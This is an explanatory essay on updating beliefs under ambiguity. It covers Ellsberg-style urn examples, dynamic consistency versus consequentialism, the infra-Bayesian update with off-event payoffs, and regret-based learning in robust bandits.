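An agent can also stay consistent by betting on black as planned, but then it must give up consequentialism, the principle that a choice should depend only on outcomes that are still possible. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2021) reports that the economist Mark Machina recommended giving up consequentialism in 1989, and that Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff later developed updating rules that abandon it.

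Judged before the draw, keeping to the plan guarantees twice as much as switching. The argument against keeping to it is that the yellow prize no longer matters once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. Suppose a second agent has the same credal set and hears the same announcement, but would have received nothing on yellow, so its best plan was to bet on red. If both agents keep to their plans, one bets on black and the other on red, even though they now have identical evidence and options.

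No updating method that uses only the credal set and the announcement can recommend both bets. Grünwald and Halpern point out that, for a convex set, the best plan against the early bookie always amounts to conditioning a single member of the set, but which member depends on the payoffs. With the yellow prize, it must be one with at least 30 black balls, and without the prize, one with at most 30. A rule that keeps to the plan must therefore take into account what the agent would have received on yellow, which infra-Bayesianism records as an off-event payoff.

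### Foreseeing the switch

An agent that can't bind itself to a plan may still be able to predict what it will do. In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz proposed that such an agent should choose the best plan that it will actually carry out. This approach, called consistent planning, was usually treated as a game between a person's present and future selves. In *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, Siniscalchi (2011) instead derives it from one individual's preferences over decision trees. The derivation uses an assumption, called sophistication, about how the individual resolves conflicts between their preferences at different points in the tree.

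Suppose the organiser offers the agent 0.6 in cash to stay out of the draw. An agent that trusts its own plan thinks the draw is worth 2/3, so it turns down the money. After the announcement it switches to red, and so follows a plan it valued at only 1/3. A sophisticated agent knows that it will switch and takes the 0.6. If it could commit to betting on black, it would enter the draw and do better still, so it would pay for a way to commit.

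An agent that foresees the second exchange avoids the pair of exchanges in which it would lose 0.3 or 0.6, but its earlier and later preferences still conflict.

### Ranking fewer options

Bewley's rule also avoids the reversal, by ranking two options only when every distribution in the set agrees. Each distribution is consistent by itself, so if they all agree before an observation, they still agree afterwards. In the urn example, betting on red is better if there are fewer than 30 black balls and worse if there are more, both before and after the announcement, so the agent never ranks the two bets.

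Grünwald and Halpern note that Walley's ordering of options has the same advantage. It also compares two options under one distribution at a time, and Walley showed that conditioning is then the only right way to update. Maximin ranks each option by its own worst case, so a change in those worst cases can reverse a ranking.

An agent that doesn't rank red and black may still switch between them for no reason. Bewley's preference for the status quo prevents this, so an agent that has planned to bet on black will keep to its plan. But an agent that happened to plan on red would also keep to its plan, so the rule doesn't ensure the guarantee of 2/3 that made black attractive to a maximin agent.

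Beissner and Zierhut (2022), in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, study which updating rules suit such agents. They consider rules that condition some or all members of the set, where the observed event alone determines which members are conditioned. Of these rules, only prior-by-prior conditioning guarantees dynamic consistency under Bewley's rule. Hanany and Klibanoff showed that none of them guarantees it under maximin.

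Prior-by-prior conditioning can still cause dilation, as it does with the painted coin. Beissner and Zierhut therefore also require that an agent keep any precise probabilities it already had, and they spell out how its probabilities must change to do so. Only maximum-likelihood updating always meets this requirement. In the urn example, it makes black twice as likely as red. An agent that follows Bewley's rule then prefers black, although it had no preference before, so it is no longer dynamically consistent.

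No rule of this kind therefore guarantees both properties for every credal set and every sequence of observations. Beissner and Zierhut's requirement is stricter than a ban on dilation, but that ban alone would lead to the same conflict, because the only rule that guarantees consistency can cause dilation.

In their model of a market, either fault can leave people with one allocation when another would be better for everyone. In one example, a trader with several priors uses maximum-likelihood updating and changes its plan. This moves prices, which leads a trader with a single prior and consistent preferences to change its plan too.

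The conflict disappears for rectangular sets. Beissner and Zierhut prove that a set is rectangular exactly when three updating rules agree at every stage: prior-by-prior conditioning, maximum-likelihood updating, and a rule that keeps only the distributions under which the evidence was least likely. In the rectangular version of the urn's set, all three rules give red a range of 1/3 to 1 after the announcement. Red's range was 1/9 to 1 beforehand, so updating doesn't widen it, but only because the agent had already given up red's exact probability.

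### What people do

Experiments suggest that people who avoid ambiguity are more likely to change their plans than to stick to them. Bleichrodt and colleagues had 157 people bet on the colour of a card drawn from a bag of 200, of which 66 were red and the rest blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Each colour made up the same share of the odd cards as of the even cards. Betting on blue if the card was odd and yellow if it was even was therefore certain to win on 67 of the 200 cards, while betting on red in both cases won on 66.

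The experimenters then announced whether the card was odd or even and let each person choose again. The combination no longer protected them, since a bet on blue among the odd cards had unknown odds, while red covered 33 cards in 100. About a third of the subjects were averse to ambiguity, and most of these respected consequentialism and violated dynamic consistency. Of the 42% who were neutral towards ambiguity, about two-thirds respected both principles, as a Bayesian would.

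Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort (2012), in *A dynamic Ellsberg urn experiment*, had found the same tendency with a three-colour urn, and it was stronger among ambiguity-averse subjects. Their subjects only imagined receiving the information, whereas Bleichrodt and colleagues' subjects actually received it, so the tendency doesn't seem to depend on whether the information is real or imagined. This is evidence that models in which agents change their plans describe how people behave, but it gives an agent no reason to change its own plan.

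### Is the reversal an argument against ambiguity aversion?

In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) think the problem starts with accepting Ellsberg's choices as rational. They argue that anyone who does so must also accept behaviour that most economists would consider absurd, such as avoiding information or letting sunk costs affect a decision.

The urn and the painted coin give some support to these charges. An agent that keeps betting on black lets a prize it can no longer win influence its choice, much as people let money they can't get back influence theirs. An agent that foresees its own switch may pay to avoid information. Making the set rectangular avoids both problems, but then the agent doesn't make Ellsberg's choices at the urn, which the theory was meant to justify.

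*The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* also argues that the sets in these theories aren't beliefs in the sense economists need, because they lack a useful notion of updating. It offers a simpler explanation of Ellsberg's choices. In ordinary life, it is sensible to be wary of a bet with unknown odds, because someone may be manipulating them, and people apply this habit to experiments where it doesn't belong. Oechssler and Roomets's students often avoided ambiguity even though nobody could have rigged their urn. This counts somewhat against the explanation, but a habit could persist in such a setting.

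*Economics and Philosophy* printed several replies in the same 2009 issue, including *Is it Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* by Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler. Another defence is that Ellsberg's examples are too narrow a test, and that the reasons for caution are easier to see in real decisions, where nobody tells the agent anything comparable to an urn's contents.

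Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with critics that the literature hasn't shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational responses to ambiguity, but he thinks an agent can still have good reason to violate the usual consistency conditions. In his view, the agent should aim to make robust choices, not to avoid ambiguity, and whether a choice is robust depends on its context. If he is right, a change of preference isn't always a mistake, though an agent that pays for two exchanges and ends up with its original ticket has still lost money for nothing.

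In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein credit Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler with exposing weaknesses in the foundations of economics. They concede that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes a belief reasonable or how an agent should form one.

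## How do infradistributions and ultradistributions update without abandoning the plan?

The infra-Bayesian update keeps a maximin agent to its plan with an off-event payoff, a function g that gives the agent's payoff in states where the observed event does not occur. If the agent at the urn hears that the ball isn't yellow, g is what it would have received on yellow, which is 1 if yellow carried the same prize as the bets and 0 if it carried nothing. The update converts this amount into an offset for each distribution in the set, so the yellow prize still counts when the agent chooses between red and black.

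### The update, step by step

Let H be the agent's infradistribution and A the observed event. For a credal set, every minimal point starts with an offset of 0. The update has three steps.

1. In each a-measure (m, b), keep the numbers that m gives to the states in A, and replace the others with 0.
2. Multiply each deleted number by the payoff g in that state, and add the total to b.
3. Subtract one amount from every offset in the set, then multiply every measure and offset by one number. Choose the two so that a payoff of 0 has the value 0 and a payoff of 1 has the value 1.

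Bayes' rule also deletes probability and rescales the rest, but this update keeps the utility that the agent expected from the deleted probability and applies the same rescaling to the whole set. Prior-by-prior conditioning rescales each distribution separately, so it loses the difference between a distribution that gave A a probability of 1 and one that gave it 1/3.

The first two steps are linear, so they map mixtures of a-measures to mixtures. The program in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* therefore updates only the extreme minimal points. It takes g to be the agent's return over a whole history, so the added offset equals the return expected from the branches that the observation has ruled out.

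We can also write the update as a formula for values. Let [f, g] be the payoff function that equals f where A occurs and g where it doesn't. The new value of f is

E_new(f) = (E_H[f, g] − E_H[0, g]) / (E_H[1, g] − E_H[0, g]).

If H comes from a single distribution μ, then E_μ[f, g] is the sum of what μ expects from f inside A and what it expects from g outside A. The part from g is the same in all four terms, so the subtractions remove it and leave

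E_new(f) = E_μ[f, 0] / μ(A),

which is Bayes' rule. The off-event payoff therefore makes no difference to an agent with one prior. With a larger set, the member that gives [f, g] its lowest value may not be the one that gives [0, g] its lowest value, and then g doesn't cancel.

### The urn, with and without a prize on yellow

As before, t is the probability of black, so each distribution in the urn's credal set is (1/3, t, 2/3 − t). Suppose yellow would have paid 1. After the first two steps, each a-measure has a mass of 1/3 on red, a mass of t on black and an offset of 2/3 − t. A payoff of 0 then has a lowest value of 0, at t = 2/3, and a payoff of 1 has the value 1 for every t, so the third step changes nothing. The two bets are worth

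red: 1/3 + (2/3 − t) = 1 − t, which has a minimum of 1/3,

black: t + (2/3 − t) = 2/3 for every t.

The agent planned to bet on black, and it still prefers black.

Now suppose yellow would have paid nothing. The masses are the same, but every offset is 0. A sure payoff of 1 has its lowest value, 1/3, at t = 0, so the third step multiplies everything by 3. The masses become 1 on red and 3t on black, which makes the bet on red worth 1 and the bet on black worth 0. The agent again keeps to its plan, because without a yellow prize it would have planned to bet on red. The value of 1 means that the bet on red guarantees as much as a sure payoff of 1 would, even though red isn't certain, because the worst urn for both is the one with no black balls.

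If the prize on yellow is y, where y is between 0 and 1, the same calculation gives red a value of 1/(1 + 2y) and black a value of 2y/(1 + 2y).

| Prize on yellow | Updated value of red | Updated value of black |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The preference and the best plan both change at y = 1/2. When the prize on yellow is 1/2, both plans have a lower expectation of 1/3 before the draw.

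The off-event payoff also affects which members of the set matter. When g = 1, a member that made the observation unlikely gets a large offset. The urn with no black balls, for instance, has an offset of 2/3, so under it every bet with non-negative payoffs is worth at least 2/3. The worst case therefore tends to come from members that made the observation likely. When g = 0, a member that made the observation unlikely has little mass and no offset, so every bet has a low value under it and it tends to determine the minimum. Kosoy and Appel conclude that an agent that doesn't care what happens outside the event should use g = 1, even though g = 0 may look like the natural choice.

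### The same update with losses

With g = 1, each updated a-measure for the urn has a scale of 1/3 + t and an offset of 2/3 − t, which add up to 1. This makes the updated infradistribution cohomogeneous, and therefore equivalent to a homogeneous ultradistribution applied to losses. The ultradistribution's members are the contributions that give at most 1/3 to red and at most 2/3 to black. One of them, (1/3, 2/3), is a full probability distribution. In the contribution (1/3, 0), the missing mass of 2/3 is the probability that the ball was yellow and the agent had already won.

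The update is simpler in this form. If the loss is 1 minus the payoff, the best prize has a loss of 0, so there is nothing to add for the states outside A. The agent deletes the mass outside A from each contribution and divides what remains by the largest remaining total. For a credal set and a loss function L, this gives

new maximum loss = upper(L inside A, 0 outside) / upper(A).

For the urn, the largest remaining total is 1. The maximum expected loss is 2/3 for a bet on red and 1/3 for a bet on black, so the agent still chooses black.

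This is Dempster's formula, a ratio of two maximums, with a loss in place of an event. In the urn example, it agrees with maximum-likelihood updating for payoffs from 0 to 1. The two differ in Cheng's example with three states, where this formula gives a bet on the first state a maximum loss of 3/4, and so a value of 1/4, while maximum-likelihood updating gives it a value of 1/2.

### Why the plan survives

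The formula for E_new(f) takes the value of the plan [f, g], subtracts a constant and divides by a positive number. Neither operation can change a ranking. If one plan was better than another before the observation, and both give g outside A, it is still better afterwards. Rearranging the formula gives

E_H[f, g] = E_H[0, g] + P_g(A) × E_new(f),

where P_g(A) = E_H[1, g] − E_H[0, g]. For a single distribution, P_g(A) is the probability of A. In general it measures how much is at stake in A: the difference between what the agent can guarantee with a payoff of 1 throughout A and with a payoff of 0.

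Requiring both plans to give g outside A is a real but reasonable restriction. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, consider someone who divides a fixed budget among bets on several events. Once one of the events has occurred, that person would prefer to have bet the whole budget on it. A sensible consistency condition can't forbid that preference, so it should compare only plans with the same consequences outside the event that occurred.

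In the urn, the members of the set disagree about how likely the announcement was. It might seem enough to weight each member by that probability and leave out the offsets. Kosoy and Appel (who writes as Diffractor) show in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) that it isn't. Someone tosses a fair coin, and the agent sees the result and says "heads" or "tails". There are two hypotheses about the reward:

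- Under COPY, the agent receives 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 if it doesn't.
- Under REVERSE HEADS, the agent receives 0.5 on tails whatever it says. On heads, it receives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

If the agent can't randomise, its best plan is to say "tails" every time, which is worth 0.5 under COPY and 0.75 under REVERSE HEADS. Naming the correct side each time is worth 1 under COPY but only 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS.

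The coin lands heads. Both hypotheses gave this a probability of 1/2, so weighting them by likelihood changes nothing. Each answer now pays 1 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other, and an agent that simply conditions has no reason to prefer either. The plan to say "tails" on tails, however, had an expected value of 0.5 under COPY and 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS. With these amounts as offsets, the values before the third step are:

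| After heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as it planned. If it had planned to say "heads" on tails, the offsets would be 0 and 0.25, and "heads" would now be the better answer because its lowest value would be 0.25, compared with 0 for "tails". The update gives the best continuation of whatever plan supplies g, even if that plan is bad.

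The same bookkeeping removes the incentive to avoid free evidence about the painted coin. For the bet that wins 3 on heads and loses 1 on tails, the best plan was to accept whichever word appeared. Let x again be the probability of q. When the agent sees "q", its offset is the amount it expected from accepting after "not q", which is (3 − 4x)/2. Accepting brings the total to 1 for every x. Declining leaves only the offset, which is −1/2 at x = 1. The agent accepts, so it has no reason to pay to keep the coin covered.

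If the agent updates on A and then on B, using the same g, the result is the same as updating once on the event that both occur, because either way the payoff is f where both occur and g everywhere else. Cattaneo's threshold rule lacks this property.

The update also works when an observation leaves it uncertain whether an event occurred. Let ℓ be the probability that a given state would produce the report the agent received. The update then uses ℓf + (1 − ℓ)g as the payoff in that state. Suppose the organiser mistakenly announces "not yellow" for one yellow ball in ten, and a bet on red or black loses if the ball is actually yellow. With g = 1, black is worth 3/5 instead of 2/3 and red is still worth 1/3, so the agent keeps its plan.

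### Updating a prior over infradistributions

Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent's prior gives the weight w_i to hypothesis H_i, which is itself an infradistribution. Kosoy and Appel prove a counterpart of Bayes' theorem for this case. Updating the mixture on A gives the same result as updating each hypothesis separately and mixing the results, with new weights proportional to

w_i × P_i, where P_i = E_i[1, g] − E_i[0, g].

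The proof is short. The value of a mixture is the weighted average of its components' values, so

E[f, g] = the sum of w_i × (E_i[0, g] + P_i × E_i,new(f)).

Subtracting the same expression with f = 0 removes the terms E_i[0, g]. Dividing by the sum of the w_i × P_i normalises the result.

When every hypothesis is a single distribution, P_i is the probability that hypothesis i assigns to the observation A, and the update is the ordinary Bayes' theorem. For a credal set, P_i depends on the off-event payoff g: it is the lower probability of A if g = 0 and the upper probability if g = 1.

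Suppose the agent gives weight 1/2 to the urn's credal set and 1/2 to the uniform distribution over the three colours, then hears that the ball isn't yellow.

| | P_i if g = 0 | New weight | P_i if g = 1 | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urn's credal set | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 3/5 |
| Uniform distribution | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/5 |

Under the uniform distribution, red and black are worth 1/2 each after the announcement. With g = 1, the mixture therefore values black at 3/5 × 2/3 + 2/5 × 1/2 = 3/5 and red at 2/5. With g = 0, red is worth 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 and black is worth 1/3. Both rankings match the plan the agent would have made.

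The new weights shouldn't be read as the probabilities that the hypotheses are true, because a hypothesis can gain weight whatever the agent observes. A Bayesian's probability for a hypothesis can't do this, because the present probability is an average of the possible later ones. Suppose the ball is yellow instead. With g = 1, the urn's set has P = 2/3 and the uniform distribution has P = 1/3, so the weight of the urn's set rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the ball hadn't been yellow, the weight would also have risen, to 3/5. The urn's set gains weight either way because its upper probabilities of "yellow" and "not yellow" add up to 5/3. With g = 0 it loses weight either way, falling to 1/3 if the ball isn't yellow and to 0 if it is.

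### What economists had already worked out

In 1993, Gilboa and Schmeidler defined a family of updating rules of this kind. Each rule ranks bets as if they all paid what a fixed act h pays outside the event. The rule in which h always pays the best prize leads to maximum-likelihood updating. Pires notes that the result depends on h only when the agent's preferences violate the sure-thing principle. This matches the way g cancels for a single distribution. In 1992, Machina and Schmeidler had used a rule in which h is the act the agent actually chose. An infra-Bayesian agent that takes g from its plan ranks its options in the same way.

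These rules produce a ranking, but it isn't obvious what belief corresponds to it. Hanany and Klibanoff wanted the updated agent to still be a maximin agent with a credal set. They proved that no update rule meeting this requirement can always preserve the agent's earlier ranking of all the plans that agree outside the event.

The urn with a prize of 1 on yellow shows why a credal set cannot always preserve the preferences an agent had before the draw. Before the draw, a bet of 1 on black is exactly as good as a sure 2/3 on red and black, and a bet of 1 on red is exactly as good as a sure 1/3. To preserve both comparisons, a credal set would need lower probabilities of 2/3 for black and 1/3 for red, so it could contain only the distribution that gives red 1/3 and black 2/3. An agent with this distribution would value a bet that pays 3 on black at 2, and would prefer it to a sure 1. But before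 the draw the agent preferred the sure 1, because the bet of 3 on black, together with the prize on yellow, is worth only 2/3 if the urn has no black balls.

Hanany and Klibanoff therefore require only that the agent's chosen plan remain at least as good as the other available plans that agree with it outside the event. They show that an agent can always meet this requirement by applying Bayes' rule to some members of its credal set. For the urn, their least selective rule keeps the compositions with at least 30 black balls if yellow paid 1, and those with at most 30 if yellow paid nothing. The table compares the resulting values of the two bets.

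| Updating rule | Red and black, if yellow paid 1 | Red and black, if yellow paid 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior-by-prior conditioning | 1/3 and 0 | 1/3 and 0 |
| Hanany and Klibanoff's least selective rule | 1/3 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 0 |
| Infra-Bayesian update | 1/3 and 2/3 | 1 and 0 |

With the yellow prize, an agent that follows the least selective rule strictly prefers to bet on black before the draw. Afterwards it is still willing to bet on black, but it is indifferent between that and tossing a coin to choose the colour, because both are worth 1/2. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no rule that returns a credal set can always prevent a strict preference from weakening in this way. The infra-Bayesian update prevents this because it preserves the whole ranking.

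They also show that such a rule needs more information than the event and the chosen plan. In their version of the urn, the agent thinks that the share of one uncertain colour is between 1/4 and 5/12. They add an option to each of Ellsberg's choices that pays 19/36 if either of the remaining colours is drawn. The agent's plans stay the same, but to keep to them it must give the colour with known odds an updated probability of at least 19/36 in one problem and at most 17/36 in the other. They also prove that the updated set must sometimes depend on which options were available, even when the event and the chosen plan are the same. An infra-Bayesian agent needs to know only what its plan would have paid outside the event.

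In *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (2009), Hanany and Klibanoff extended their approach to other ambiguity-averse preferences and to models based on regret. In *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (2011), Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom developed algorithms for the maximin version.

Consistent updating for maximin agents was not new in 2020, although Kosoy and Appel first listed it among their main innovations. Kosoy has since acknowledged that Gilboa and Schmeidler's paper contains an equivalent rule, and now says the novelty lies mainly in combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory. That seems right about the ranking, but it understates what a-measures add. Economists had either a ranking without a matching set of beliefs or a credal set that preserved only part of the ranking. Infradistributions include credal sets, and updating an infradistribution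 gives another infradistribution, except where the rescaling fails. The agent can therefore update repeatedly without consulting its original credal set, and can put a prior over its hypotheses.

### What the update costs

After the announcement, red is worth 1/3 to an agent that would have won on yellow and 1 to an agent that wouldn't, although both started with the same credal set and heard the same announcement. Neither number measures how likely the ball is to be red. Anyone who thinks beliefs should depend only on evidence will not accept the updated infradistribution as a belief. A defender can reply that the agent's opinion about the urn is still the credal set, and that the infradistribution only summarizes that set and the plan for use in the remaining choices. But then the update doesn't determine what the agent should believe after learning that the ball isn't yellow, which prior-by-prior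 conditioning was supposed to do.

The agent also has to know g. This is easy for a single draw, since the prize on yellow is part of the bet. In a longer problem, the payoff outside the event depends on what the agent would have done there, as in the example with COPY and REVERSE HEADS. The agent must therefore work out, or at least estimate, its behaviour in situations it now knows will never arise, whereas a Bayesian can ignore them.

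Updating a credal set usually produces an infradistribution that isn't crisp. The urn's set becomes cohomogeneous with g = 1 and homogeneous with g = 0. If yellow would have paid 1/2, the result belongs to none of the four classes. The rules for scaling payoffs and adding constants then fail. With g = 1, for example, a bet on black is worth 2/3 whether it pays 1 or 1,000, because the worst case for the larger bet is an urn with no black balls, where the bet's value comes only from the offset. The agent also can't always set aside a reward it has already received and consider only future rewards, as it could with a credal set.

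Finally, the rescaling can fail. Suppose red and yellow pay nothing and the agent learns that the ball is black. The set includes an urn with no black balls, where the agent would get nothing whatever it planned to do after seeing black, so P_g(A) is 0 and the formula divides by 0. With g = 1 this happens only if every member of the set gave the observation a probability of 0. A prior over several hypotheses also avoids the division by 0, provided that P_g(A) is above 0 for at least one of them. But a hypothesis can then lose all its weight without any evidence against it. If the agent starts with equal weights on the urn's set and the uniform distribution, and learns with g = 0 that the ball is black, the weight on the urn's set falls to 0, even though that set includes an urn with 60 black balls, which made the observation twice as likely as the uniform distribution did.

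## Can an agent learn when each of its hypotheses is a set?

An agent whose hypotheses are credal sets can learn which of them fits the world, in some cases about as fast as an agent whose hypotheses are single probability distributions, but it can't learn what every hypothesis leaves unspecified. For example, if every hypothesis allows any mixture of black and yellow balls on any draw, the agent can't learn from past draws which colour to expect next.

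Infra-Bayesianism accepts this limit so that an agent can have a true hypothesis about a world too complicated for it to describe exactly.

### When none of the hypotheses is true

A learning problem is realizable if one of the agent's hypotheses describes its environment exactly. The strongest guarantees for Bayesian learning assume this. If the prior gives the true hypothesis a weight of 1/1,000, the Bayesian's probability for any sequence of observations is at least 1/1,000 of the sequence's true probability. This limits how often its predictions can be much worse than those of the true hypothesis. If no hypothesis is true, the same argument only limits how much worse the Bayesian can predict than the best of its false hypotheses. A false hypothesis can predict fairly well on average and still recommend bad bets.

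For example, suppose the urn holds 30 red balls, and before each draw the organiser can replace the other 60 with any mixture of black and yellow. In each round the agent bets on one colour for a prize of 1. A Bayesian assumes that the mixture never changes, with a uniform prior over the probability of black. It bets on whichever of black and yellow has come up more often. When they are level, all three bets look equally good, and we can suppose it picks black. An organiser who knows this can always put in 60 balls of the other colour. The Bayesian then never wins, while someone who always bet on red would win a third of the rounds.

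The Bayesian could add hypotheses in which the organiser reacts to its bets. But an exact hypothesis about this organiser has to include a model of the Bayesian and all its hypotheses. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a general version of this difficulty, known as the grain of truth problem. Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may not belong to the class. If Bob uses such a strategy, Alice faces an opponent that none of her hypotheses describes.

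The same problem arises without an opponent. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that the physical world is far more computationally complex than any agent in it, so a family of hypotheses that included an exact description of the world would be too large to use.

Learning theorists usually respond with agnostic guarantees, which assume nothing about the environment and ensure only that the agent does nearly as well as the best strategy in some class. Kosoy and Pathak note that such guarantees are hard to obtain outside supervised learning. In bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of its choice, these guarantees can be impossible when the class is infinite. Another approach is to allow an error that depends on how far the environment is from the nearest hypothesis. According to Appel and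 Kosoy, this typically requires a hypothesis that approximates the environment well everywhere, but realistic approximations often fail in some regions.

### Hypotheses as partial descriptions

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be incomplete. It assigns each action a credal set of distributions over outcomes, and it is true if the actual distribution always belongs to the set for the action taken. Within that limit, the distribution can change from round to round and depend on everything that has happened so far. One such hypothesis is "Red has a probability of 1/3 on every draw". It is true of the organiser who defeats the Bayesian, and an agent can hold it without modelling the organiser or itself.

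Kosoy's example of a realistic application is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. In a simplified version in Kosoy (2024), *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, one road leads from a residential district to the beach, another from the district to the cinema, and a third crosses both. Each hypothesis gives the expected number of trips on the third road and the expected total of beach and cinema trips. It leaves open how that total divides between the two, which might depend on the weather, the films showing or the lights themselves.

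Standard methods don't fit this problem. The simplest ones assume that a given timing always produces the same distribution of traffic. Others allow the traffic to change arbitrarily, but when there are infinitely many timings, they work only if the reward varies regularly with the timing. Drivers might all change their habits when a red light exceeds a certain length, which would break that assumption. The partial hypotheses remain true even if either assumption fails.

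When actions have lasting effects, a hypothesis assigns a credal set to each policy (a rule for choosing an action after any history). *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of introductory essays, describes how an agent can obtain such hypotheses by simplifying a detailed model. The agent groups many states into one, without trying to predict the details within each group. A cleaning robot might treat each room as a single state. If its chance of getting through the door in the next minute is between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on where in the room it is, the simplified model contains that whole range. A performance guarantee for the simplified model then also holds for the detailed one.

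### Regret against a guarantee

To say how well an agent learns, we need a benchmark for its reward. The one used here is the best guarantee available to someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what will happen within the limits it sets. For a hypothesis h and an action x, let v_h(x) be the lower expectation of the reward over the credal set for x, and let V_h be the highest value of v_h(x) for any action. The regret over T rounds is

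T × V_h − (the expected total reward).

In the urn with the changeable mixture, the hypothesis that fixes only the probability of red has V_h = 1/3. The Bayesian who never wins has a regret of 333 after 1,000 rounds, and an agent that always bets on red has none.

A class of hypotheses is learnable if some policy has regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, whichever hypothesis is true. The average regret per round then approaches zero. For example, if regret grows like √T, it is about 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and about 1,000 after a million rounds, or 0.001 per round.

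This benchmark is weaker than the best policy for the actual environment, but measuring against that policy would make learning impossible even in simple cases. Suppose the organiser secretly tosses a fair coin before each draw to decide whether the 60 balls will be black or yellow. Someone who saw the coin would win two-thirds of the time, but nobody else can expect to win more than a third of the time. An agent's expected shortfall from the stronger benchmark therefore grows by at least 1/3 every round.

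Another common benchmark is the best fixed choice in hindsight. An agent can approach it when it has only a few actions to choose from. But Appel and Kosoy point to a family of problems with several steps per episode in which the lower bound on regret against this benchmark grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Under the weaker benchmark, an agent can still do better than the worst case when the environment is more favourable. Suppose the agent at the urn also considers the hypothesis that the other 60 balls are always black. If that is true, the vaguer hypothesis about red is true as well, but an agent that knows the more precise one is guaranteed 2/3. An agent with low regret under both hypotheses must therefore win nearly two-thirds of the rounds. If the organiser starts to vary the mixture, only the vaguer hypothesis remains true, and the guarantee falls back to 1/3. Appel and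 Kosoy observe that, in general, an agent with low regret on every hypothesis earns on average at least about as much as the best guarantee of any true hypothesis.

### Why put probabilities on sets?

An infra-Bayesian agent often has an ordinary prior over its hypotheses and uses it to average their worst cases. Putting exact probabilities on sets but not on the distributions inside them can seem odd. And if the agent uses sets because none of its exact hypotheses is true, it is unclear what its prior probabilities are probabilities of.

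Kosoy replies to the second point that an incomplete hypothesis can be true even when no exact hypothesis in the class is. We can imagine an ideal prior that favours simple exact hypotheses but has far too many to compute with. If we replace each exact hypothesis with a manageable, incomplete one that is consistent with it, the weights of the ideal prior carry over to the incomplete hypotheses.

Kosoy also treats the prior as a way to set priorities for learning. No policy can learn arbitrarily complicated hypotheses equally quickly, so it makes sense to care less about regret on the complicated ones, and a prior gives them less weight. The agent still learns them eventually. If we measure regret by the worst case that a hypothesis allows, it is never negative, so a limit on the average regret also limits the regret on each hypothesis. Suppose there are ten equally weighted hypotheses and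 some policy has a regret of at most 0.001 per round under each. The policy that is best for the prior then has an average regret of at most 0.001 per round, and its regret under any single hypothesis is at most ten times that, or 0.01.

An agent also doesn't need a single prior over its hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel's regret bounds hold for every hypothesis in a class without requiring a prior. An agent could also have a set of priors.

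These replies justify the prior better as a tool for designing learners than as a state of belief. Several hypotheses can be true at once, so their weights are not probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities. The ideal-prior account does give the weights a meaning, but it assumes that the agent has one exact distribution in principle and uses sets only because it can't compute with that distribution. Someone who thinks the evidence itself doesn't support exact probabilities would have to reject that assumption.

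### The robust bandit

Most results about learning with sets concern a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which the options are called arms. Kosoy called the version with credal sets an imprecise bandit, and later papers call it a robust bandit. An adversary first picks the true hypothesis from a class that the learner knows. Each round then has four steps:

1. The learner picks an arm.
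2. The adversary picks any distribution from the credal set that the true hypothesis assigns to that arm.
3. An outcome comes up at random from that distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives a reward, which is a known function of the arm and the outcome.

The adversary stands for anything the hypothesis leaves open, such as the weather in the traffic example, and needn't be a real opponent.

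When there are only a few arms, existing algorithms for adversarial bandits work. With infinitely many, the learner can't try them all, so it must be able to learn something about the other arms from the ones it tries. Kosoy therefore assumes that each hypothesis consists of linear equations about the expected outcome. The traffic hypotheses have two equations, one for each unknown constant.

Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the results so far and acts on the most optimistic one, meaning the one with the highest guaranteed reward. It is still pessimistic about what will happen under that hypothesis, since the guarantee is for the worst case. The algorithm plays the arm that is best under the chosen hypothesis for many rounds and looks at the average outcome. If the average fits the hypothesis, the reward is close to that hypothesis's guarantee, which is at least as high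 as the true hypothesis's guarantee, so there is little regret. If the average doesn't fit, the algorithm can rule out a substantial part of the remaining hypotheses. This can happen only a limited number of times.

Over N rounds, the regret of this algorithm is at most proportional to

(R / S) × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √N,

apart from logarithmic factors and a smaller term. D_Z is the number of dimensions of the space of hypotheses, and D_W is the number of independent equations in each hypothesis. R is larger when the equations respond very unevenly to changes in the hypothesis.

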